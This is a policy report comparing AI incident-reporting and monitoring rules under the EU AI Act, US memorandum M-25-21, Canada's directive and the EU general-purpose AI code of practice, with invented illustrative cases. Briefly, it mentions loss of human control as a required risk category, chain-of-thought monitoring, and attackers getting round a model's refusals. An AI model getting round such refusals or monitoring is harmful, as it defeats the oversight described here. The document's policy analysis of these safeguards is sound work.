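*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The table shows the maximum time allowed for reporting, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

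| Who | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| Provider | Report a serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Provider | Report a death | 10 days |
| Provider | Report irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several EU countries | 2 days |
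| Market surveillance authority | Take appropriate measures | 7 days from the provider's report |
| National authorities | Notify the European Commission | Immediately |

A provider has more time to report a death than the loss of an electricity substation, but it must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link with its AI system. If the facts are still unclear, it can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

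After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Restoring the previous version, as the software company did for the garden chain in March, could be such a change. Under Article 73, the company should first preserve the faulty version and its logs, and tell the authority what it intends to change. The article doesn't require permission, so this need not delay an urgent fix for long.

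### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on these duties. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published the final version yet.

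The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) clarifies some of them. For a deployer, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over its reporting duties. Hospitalisation counts as serious harm to health. Misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy count as incidents or malfunctions, but a provider has to report them only if they lead to one of the four kinds of harm. The draft was clearly unfinished, since several lists of examples end in an ellipsis.

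For discrimination, the Commission's most important proposal is that providers report only breaches of fundamental rights that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". Its examples of reportable breaches include a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or people from certain neighbourhoods. The Act requires harm to health or property to be "serious" but does not apply that word to breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission rejects the literal reading, under which a provider would have to report a single unlawful refusal of a loan.

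The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. That is a fair concern, since an authority with few staff could miss the important cases. But the draft also describes reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns, and a filter based on scale works against that purpose. If twenty small lenders each saw three suspicious refusals, none would have a large-scale breach to report, and only someone who saw all sixty refusals could recognise the pattern. The provider is best placed to see them all, which makes its own monitoring under Article 72 more important. A court could also disagree with the Commission, because the words "large scale" do not appear in the Act's definition.

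The draft takes a broad view of causation. An incident counts if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even if a person made the final decision. For example, a loan officer's signature on a refusal does not exempt the bank from reporting. However, the draft excludes harm from users' wrong and unexpected use of the system. Providers therefore have to report malicious misuse only if it was reasonably foreseeable, which gives them some incentive to call an attack unforeseeable.

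Another difficulty is that a discriminatory system may work exactly as designed. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, yet one of its examples is a model that uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods. Such a model may predict missed payments with the accuracy stated in its documentation. The example suggests that the Commission counts the discriminatory result itself as the incident, and the final guidance would be clearer if it stated this.

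Financial firms already report major IT failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on the sector's computer systems. To avoid double reporting, Article 73 of the AI Act requires firms with equivalent duties to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A bank that provides its own credit-scoring system therefore mainly has to report discrimination under the AI Act.

### Keeping the fundamental rights assessment up to date

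Article 27 is the part of the Act closest to an AI impact assessment. Before first using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must assess how that use could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, lists education, health care, social services and housing as examples of public services. The garden chain would not need such an assessment for its planned shops in Ireland, even though its CV tool is high-risk.

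The deployer describes how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups this may affect, and what harm they could suffer. It also sets out what it will do if the harm occurs, how people will oversee the system, and how anyone affected can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

The deployer must update the information if it considers during use that any of these elements "has changed or is no longer up to date". Unlike ISO/IEC 42005's list of changes, this trigger also covers a newly discovered bias that was in the system from the start. But the duty depends on what the deployer "considers", and Article 27 sets no fixed review date, so a deployer that never examines its results may never conclude that its assessment is wrong. Article 27 also does not clearly require the deployer to send the authority an updated version.

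### From a complaint to a fix

In an invented case set in 2028, an Irish bank uses a credit-scoring system to decide on personal loans. A software company first sold the system that January, after the postponed rules for credit scoring had begun to apply. The bank's fundamental rights assessment lists young people and women as groups at risk, but not people from particular neighbourhoods.

On 3 May, a nurse complains that the bank refused her a car loan but gave one to a colleague with the same salary and larger debts. One refusal proves little, but by 10 May five more people from the same part of the city have complained, and the compliance officer checks the logs to compare applicants with similar incomes and debts. The bank approved 430 of 1,000 such applicants in four districts (43%) and 2,600 of 4,000 elsewhere (65%). Chance would almost never produce such a wide gap in groups of this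 size. Census figures show that the four districts have the city's highest shares of ethnic minority residents.

On 12 May, the officer concludes that the system is probably discriminating on a large scale. The bank stops using the scores and gives new applications to loan officers. The same day, it informs the software company and then the authority, within the 24-hour limit in the Commission's draft.

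The software company first saves a copy of the model, its settings and its logs. Next, it checks its other customers, two banks in Portugal and Austria, and finds that both still use an older version without the problem. If the system had been discriminating in all three countries at once, the company might have had to report a widespread infringement within two days.

By 16 May, the company has reproduced the gap on its own computers. A causal link is now reasonably likely, so the company sends the authority an incomplete report without waiting for the deadline. The authority informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and has until 23 May to take appropriate measures. On 18 May, the company finds that an update on 6 March caused the gap by adding the rate of missed payments in each applicant's neighbourhood.

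The company completes its report on 26 May, one day before the deadline if the 15 days run from the bank's discovery. Under Article 73, the period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, while the Commission's draft mentions only the provider. The difference hardly matters here because the bank called at once. If the bank had waited three weeks, the company could have missed the deadline before it heard of the problem, so the company would be wise to require prompt notice in its contracts.

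After informing the authority of its plan, the company removes the neighbourhood variable and retrains the model. The bank wants to know whether the new version treats ethnic minority applicants fairly within each district, which census figures can't show. Article 4a, added in 2026, allows deployers to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias if no other data will do. The article requires the bank to secure the data, delete them after correcting the bias, and not pass them on. The bank therefore asks past applicants to volunteer the information, runs the test itself and gives the software company only the totals.

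The new version would have approved 62% of the applicants from the four districts and 64% of the others. The bank starts using it on 9 June and adds the affected neighbourhoods and a monthly comparison of districts to its fundamental rights assessment. The software company adds the same comparison to its monitoring plan. It also has to decide whether the retraining was a "substantial modification", which would require a new check of the system's conformity with the Act.

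The bank reviews the applications of the 570 people it refused in the four districts because some of those people could bring discrimination claims. Neither Article 20 nor Article 73 requires this review.

Everyone in this example met their deadlines, yet the faulty update was in use for more than nine weeks before the bank stopped it. The time limits in Article 73 don't cover those weeks because they start only when someone becomes aware of the incident. A company that checks its system less often will therefore have less to report. Only the duty to actively monitor discourages this, and its strength depends on how demanding authorities are when they read the monitoring plans.

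### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Articles 20, 26 and 27 are among the postponed provisions. The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

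The main substantive change to the monitoring rules is that the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The original Article 72 required one by 2 February 2026. The amended article instead requires guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The plan itself remains compulsory. Parliament and Council argue that providers can now design monitoring to suit their own organisation. This should help companies that already have a good system, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans in different formats. Providers of Annex III systems also get less time to prepare. Their duties now begin three months after the guidance is due, whereas the original timetable gave them six months after the template.

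The amendment also changed who receives some reports. Providers generally have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office when the same company or group develops both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is based on, or when the AI is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. Systems provided by financial institutions are an exception if financial supervisors oversee them. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to report incidents involving the models themselves.

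AI in machinery now falls outside most of the Act. The Commission has to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, including ones based on Articles 72 and 73, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply

On paper, Articles 72 and 73 still apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but these two articles are in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the general date did not change. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives 2 August 2026 for Article 73, but its copy of *Article 26* gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

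In practice, the two articles apply to almost nothing yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with requirements in Section 2, which don't apply yet either.

The amended Article 111 supports the same conclusion. It exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the start date of Chapter III, unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. The chapter's sections have different start dates, but the amendment's preamble refers to the "relevant provisions", which most naturally means the postponed ones. On that reading, a credit-scoring system sold today is exempt from both articles at least until December 2027.

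The Parliament and Council thus left Articles 72 and 73 in force but postponed nearly everything that gives them effect. If the Irish bank had discovered its problem this year, the software company would have had no practical duty to report it under the AI Act. The discrimination would still have been unlawful under equality and data protection law, but the authority might not have heard about it.

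### The case for and against the delay

The Parliament and Council say they postponed the rules mainly because technical standards were late. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, and companies were relying on the standards for ways to measure and document it. Many would have had to build compliance systems in early 2026 and perhaps rebuild them once the standards appeared. Several countries had also been slow to set up authorities to supervise the rules. According to the amendment's preamble, starting on time risked significantly increasing costs. If deployers are as poorly prepared as the IAPP article suggests, many would also have broken the rules on the first day.

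This argument is stronger for design requirements than for incident reporting. A software company doesn't need a technical standard to tell an authority that its product has been turning down people from minority neighbourhoods. Early reports could also have shown the people writing the standards which failures occur in practice. Reporting does need an authority to receive the reports and a clear definition of what to report, and neither was fully in place. But lawmakers could have started with a narrow duty, such as reporting deaths and proven discrimination, in the countries that were ready.

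The exemption for older systems may do greater harm. The original Act exempted systems on the market before 2 August 2026, and the amendment moves that date back by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by two years for Annex I products. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those intended for private companies have no final deadline.

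The exemption rewards providers for selling early and then leaving the design alone. Yet a model that stays the same while borrowers, jobs and prices change is especially prone to drift, so it needs monitoring more than most. The exemption may be short-lived in credit scoring if lenders redesign their models every few years, but it could last much longer for a cheap hiring tool that nobody updates. A bank or employer that buys such a system in 2027 can still protect itself by writing the duties of Articles 72 and 73 into the contract and attaching the provider's monitoring plan.

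## The US government's rules for its own high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around their riskiest AI or stop using it. The deadline fell while the EU was postponing its duties for high-risk systems. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memorandum combines an impact assessment, monitoring and a duty to shut systems down.

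M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum of March 2024, M-24-10, and kept many of its safeguards. It binds agencies whether they build their AI or buy it, but it does not cover national security systems and it exempts intelligence agencies from the safeguards. It creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit because an agency skipped its monitoring would have to rely on another law in court.

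### How a use becomes high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. The label applies to each use separately, so the same language model can be high-impact when it ranks benefit claims but not when it drafts a newsletter.

Vought lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, face recognition in law enforcement, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services. An official can overturn the presumption by finding that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. The official must then notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time.

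Most federal AI helps a person decide, and the memorandum leaves room for dispute over whether such uses are high-impact. It states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and that risks arise even if the AI "merely informs" a decision. The phrase "*a* principal basis" also implies that a decision can have more than one. But an agency that wants to avoid the label can always argue that the principal basis was the official's own judgement.

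### What the assessment must contain

Suppose an agency that pays disaster aid uses a model to flag claims as possible fraud, and investigators hold back payment on the flagged claims until they have checked them. The agency must complete an impact assessment before it starts using the model. The document has seven parts:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency works now
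- the quality of the data and the model, and their fitness for the purpose
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with plans to reduce the harm
- a schedule and procedures for reassessment
- costs and expected savings
- the comments of a reviewer from the same agency who took no part in the development
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The agency must update the assessment "periodically" but chooses the dates itself. It must also plan for reassessment after a significant modification, which Vought defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. This covers changes of purpose and context as well as software updates. If the disaster-aid agency started using its hurricane model on wildfire claims, it would need to reassess even if the software stayed the same. As with ISO/IEC 42005's list of changes, a flaw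 present from the start doesn't count as a modification.

### What agencies must monitor

Section 4(b)(iii) of the memorandum requires agencies, where feasible, to test the AI and have people review it periodically for harm to its performance and security and for possible violations of privacy, civil rights or civil liberties law. They must design the monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in the data or the context of use. When they find a problem, they must take appropriate measures to reduce it. They must also keep proper documentation and, where possible, make the evaluation traceable so that others can follow how they reached their conclusions.

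In the disaster-aid example, the model normally flags 4% of claims, and investigators confirm fraud in half of them. After a hurricane, many families apply from motels and relatives' homes, and the mismatched addresses raise their fraud scores. The model now flags 9% of claims, of which only a fifth are fraudulent. For every 10,000 claims, the number of honest families waiting for their money has risen from 200 to 720, even though the software hasn't changed. Monitoring that meets section 4(b)(iii) should be able to detect this change in the data. But the section sets no interval, so an agency that reviews its model every January could miss the effect of a September hurricane for four months and still describe its reviews as periodic. M-24-10 had required a review at least once a year.

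The duty covers vulnerabilities, through its reference to security, and discrimination, through civil rights law. It doesn't name misuse, though the memorandum elsewhere lists inappropriate repurposing and deliberate manipulation as sources of risk. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that M-25-21 also dropped an explicit requirement to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups. An agency can hardly look for civil rights violations without comparing groups, but it could now more easily defend skipping the comparison.

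Unlike Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the memorandum sets no deadline for reporting a serious incident to an outside authority. It does require two other practices that can reveal problems. Agencies must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and they must give users and the public a way to send feedback. In the hurricane case, the agency might well notice a jump in successful appeals before its next scheduled test.

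### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

A pilot is exempt from the safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The people involved should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption makes sense because an agency can't learn how a tool performs in real conditions without trying it. But Vought sets no maximum duration or number of people.

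The chief AI officer can also waive one or more safeguards for a specific application. A waiver requires a written risk assessment showing that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must publish a summary. Some agencies have set a stricter test. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

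An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that lacks the required safeguards, unless it has an exemption or a waiver. It also needs a plan to suspend AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", and must stop using the AI altogether if it can't adequately reduce the risk. Outsiders can spot a missing assessment fairly easily, but only an agency that measures performance can tell when it is poor, and each agency decides for itself what level is appropriate. OMB can demand evidence of compliance, but the memorandum doesn't specify a penalty.

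### What agencies had done by April 2026

FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline. The table gives some results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
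| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal data |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, as not high-impact |
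| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security | Published no update and did not reply |

Read plainly, M-25-21 required the Environmental Protection Agency to obtain a waiver or suspend the AI use for which it had not finished the required work. The agency instead told FedScoop that the work was "underway". NASA's own inventory contradicted its spokesperson's assurance, which shows why such assurances are weak evidence. The VA did far more paperwork than any other agency in the table, and its four withdrawals suggest that the deadline had some effect.

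Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department also labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. The safeguard fields for high-impact uses were mostly complete by then, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, but the department had also reclassified several uses so that the rules no longer applied to them. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had already filled in. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot"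 and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress". The reader had been operational since September 2025, which makes it hard to describe as a pilot of limited duration, and DHS gave no justification in the inventory.

Other changes in the same update were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The duty to stop may have been meant to bring about such retirements, but Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, could only guess that ICE retired the score because it had not worked as intended.

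A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its bans on certain uses. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, which includes M-25-21, so that policy's conditions on annual recertification and reporting to OMB should still apply to waivers of the safeguards for high-impact AI. They would not obviously apply to waivers of the department's own bans.

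### Reclassification as correction or escape

OMB's combined inventory of 14 April 2026 lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, with 1,818 of those uses deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About 12% of the uses were high-impact, compared with roughly 16% in the equivalent categories a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies had presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they were not, about one for every four they did classify as high-impact.

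NASA alone added some 400 entries, mostly because it began to list research projects, so the falling share doesn't prove evasion. But differences in the departments' work don't easily explain why their shares vary so much. High-impact uses make up 59% of the VA's inventory, 36% of Justice's and 23% of Homeland Security's, while Health and Human Services labeled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Some gap is reasonable because the VA runs hospitals, but surely not one this wide.

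One of the health department's downgrades may be justified. In 2024 the department listed a tool that sorted reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which ones to handle first. The similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting facts from the reports and checking that the forms are complete. If the tool no longer ranks the reports, it has less influence on what happens to a child, though staff may still overlook a danger that it fails to extract.

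The department's plan to have a language model "do the first cut at scoring" nursing scholarship applicants' essays is harder to defend, because the inventory does not even list the use as presumed high-impact. An applicant with a low first score could lose access to education, which the memorandum's definition explicitly covers. The tool was not yet in use, so the department still has time to change the label.

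Homeland Security says that ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts people's addresses from records, outputs only addresses and is not a "principal basis" for any decision, FedScoop reports. Officers check the leads before they act, but an address determines which home they go to, and an outdated one could send them to the wrong family.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, extended the same reasoning to hiring. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but the agency's memo advises that AI used to evaluate applicants generally isn't if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes the agency's chief information officer as saying that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating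 all AI in hiring as high-impact. A federal office could therefore use the garden chain's CV tool, which the EU classes as high-risk, without an impact assessment or monitoring.

This approach is weak because it assumes the review takes place. The garden chain's recruiters were also supposed to read CVs, but some rejected applicants without opening them. An agency would discover skipped reviews through monitoring, but M-25-21 no longer requires it to monitor once it has decided that the use is not high-impact. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls the defence that a human reviews the output a fallacy. Staff cuts weaken that defence further. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the judgement in its title to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture.

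Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would also cover many harmless tools, such as a search engine that an official consults before a decision. An agency could match its safeguards to each tool's risk, roughly as Canada does.

### Canada's scored assessment

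The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers in administrative decisions, so it still applies when an official signs the decision letter.

The department first completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. A system with a raw score of 55% would then drop from level III to level II, where it can decide without direct human involvement.

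Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule to catch unintended results and verify that the system complies with the law and the directive. They must also review and update the questionnaire on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. As in the US, the department chooses the schedule and answers the questions itself, so it can still understate the risk. But it has to publish the results, so critics can challenge particular answers. In contrast, critics of Homeland Security's ELITE label have only one sentence about addresses to challenge.

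### What audits have found

Most evidence on US compliance comes from the agencies' inventories. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cautions that these are self-reported and inconsistent, and that some offices are unsure what to report. Some entries also lack a fixed identifier, so a reader can't always tell whether an agency has retired a tool or renamed it.

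An inventory entry can be complete and still contain little information. ICE agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from face photographs. When asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, DHS answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes, which quotes the answer, notes that the inventory gives no results or performance rate, and that ICE says it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. The protocols may be excellent, but a reader can't tell. An error rate, the date of the last test and the number of successful complaints would have been more informative.

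In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that Homeland Security's January AI inventory contained the required information, but it did not examine whether the tools worked. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department fell short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards. EconoTimes cites an earlier audit in which the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found 66 AI uses that officials had left out of the public inventory without formal justification.

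In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses of AI and had listed none. The agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans but had left it out of its inventory. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 supports the inspector general's view because it lists fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

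The VA's inspector general has come closest to examining monitoring itself. VA OIG (2026) warned in January that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The full inquiry, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 according to FedScoop, covered two chat tools that clinical staff were using, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) counted 135 prompts, 79 of them clinical, on an internal site where staff shared prompts.

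The department had not classed either chat tool as high-impact, and its leaders compared them to search engines. It did class a separate tool that drafts notes of medical appointments as high-impact, which brought testing and human oversight. VA OIG also found no AI-specific way to report safety events related to AI-generated documentation. The inquiry ended before the April deadline, so the VA may have improved since. But the 90 sets of compliance fields it published that month covered only high-impact uses, so even accurate entries would not show errors in a chat tool that was not classed as high-impact.

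## The EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models

Unlike a federal agency buying a fraud-detection model, the developer of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks, does not know what the model will be used for. The language model behind the garden chain's CV tool can also write software and answer medical questions, and customers will find uses for it that its developer never considered.

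The developer also sees only part of that use. If the CV tool sends its requests to the developer's servers, the developer may see CVs coming in and scores going out, but not who got an interview. If the software company has downloaded the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer sees nothing. The developer therefore can't work through the effects on applicants, recruiters and store managers the way the garden chain did. The EU's rules for the most capable models focus instead on what a model can do and on a few very large harms.

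### Article 55 and the code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, this risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that use the model. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have duties under Article 55. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

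Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect them.

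The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also consider other risks, including discrimination, but need to pursue those only if they identify them as systemic.

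This leaves a gap for the garden chain. A reversal of hiring bias between model generations, like the one Gao, Jiang and Yan found, could harm thousands of applicants, but a developer might reasonably conclude that it isn't a systemic risk and not monitor for it.

### What developers must monitor after release

Under the code, post-market monitoring lasts from a model's release until its developer stops offering it. The developer gathers information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Developers can also analyse inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, or monitor the model's hidden chain of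 thought, the working text it produces before an answer.

Developers have to "take into account" these eleven methods but could adopt only some of them. The requirement is stricter for a developer's own products, such as a chatbot, where it must monitor the model as part of the product. For products like the CV tool, the developer depends more on what other companies tell it, so the code requires it to tell those companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

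### What outside evaluators may see

Developers also have to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their models. The evaluators can test the most capable version on the market, read its chain of thought where one exists, and test the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing this last version is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

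The code protects evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. The developer can't take legal or technical action against them for testing a model or publishing their findings. The developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. It also can't train its models on the tests without permission.

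But the developer writes the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are adequate. It can also refuse this access for a model it considers at least as safe as one it has already assessed. An evaluator with a reputation for finding embarrassing faults may therefore have trouble getting access.

### When the risk report must change

The code's closest equivalent to an impact assessment is the Model Report, which a developer gives the AI Office by the time it releases a model. It contains the test results, the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its model is safe as long as it can't run programs by itself. Giving the model that ability would then trigger a reassessment.

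The developer must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the reasons given in the report. This could be a new capability, a new use or research showing that the original tests were unreliable. It could also be a serious incident or near miss, even one that involves only a similar model, so an accident at one company should prompt its competitors to review their own reports.

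If the developer plans to change a released model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish the update before the changed version goes on the market. In other cases it must finish within a "reasonable" time. For its most capable models, it must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed, the developer plans to release a more capable model within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe. The developer must send each updated report to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval.

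### Deadlines for serious incidents

The periods below start when the developer learns that its model was involved. They also apply if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
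| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, has no separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, the initial report describes what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. The root cause analysis can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep its records for at least five years.

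The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, with fields based on the code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A common form lets the AI Office compare incidents at different companies, which matters if similar models share a weakness.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

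The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, which the Commission offers to all providers of general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

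The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office prefers to discuss its concerns with the company first, in "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if the dialogues fail.

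The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. These channels could bring in evidence that a developer has missed or kept to itself.

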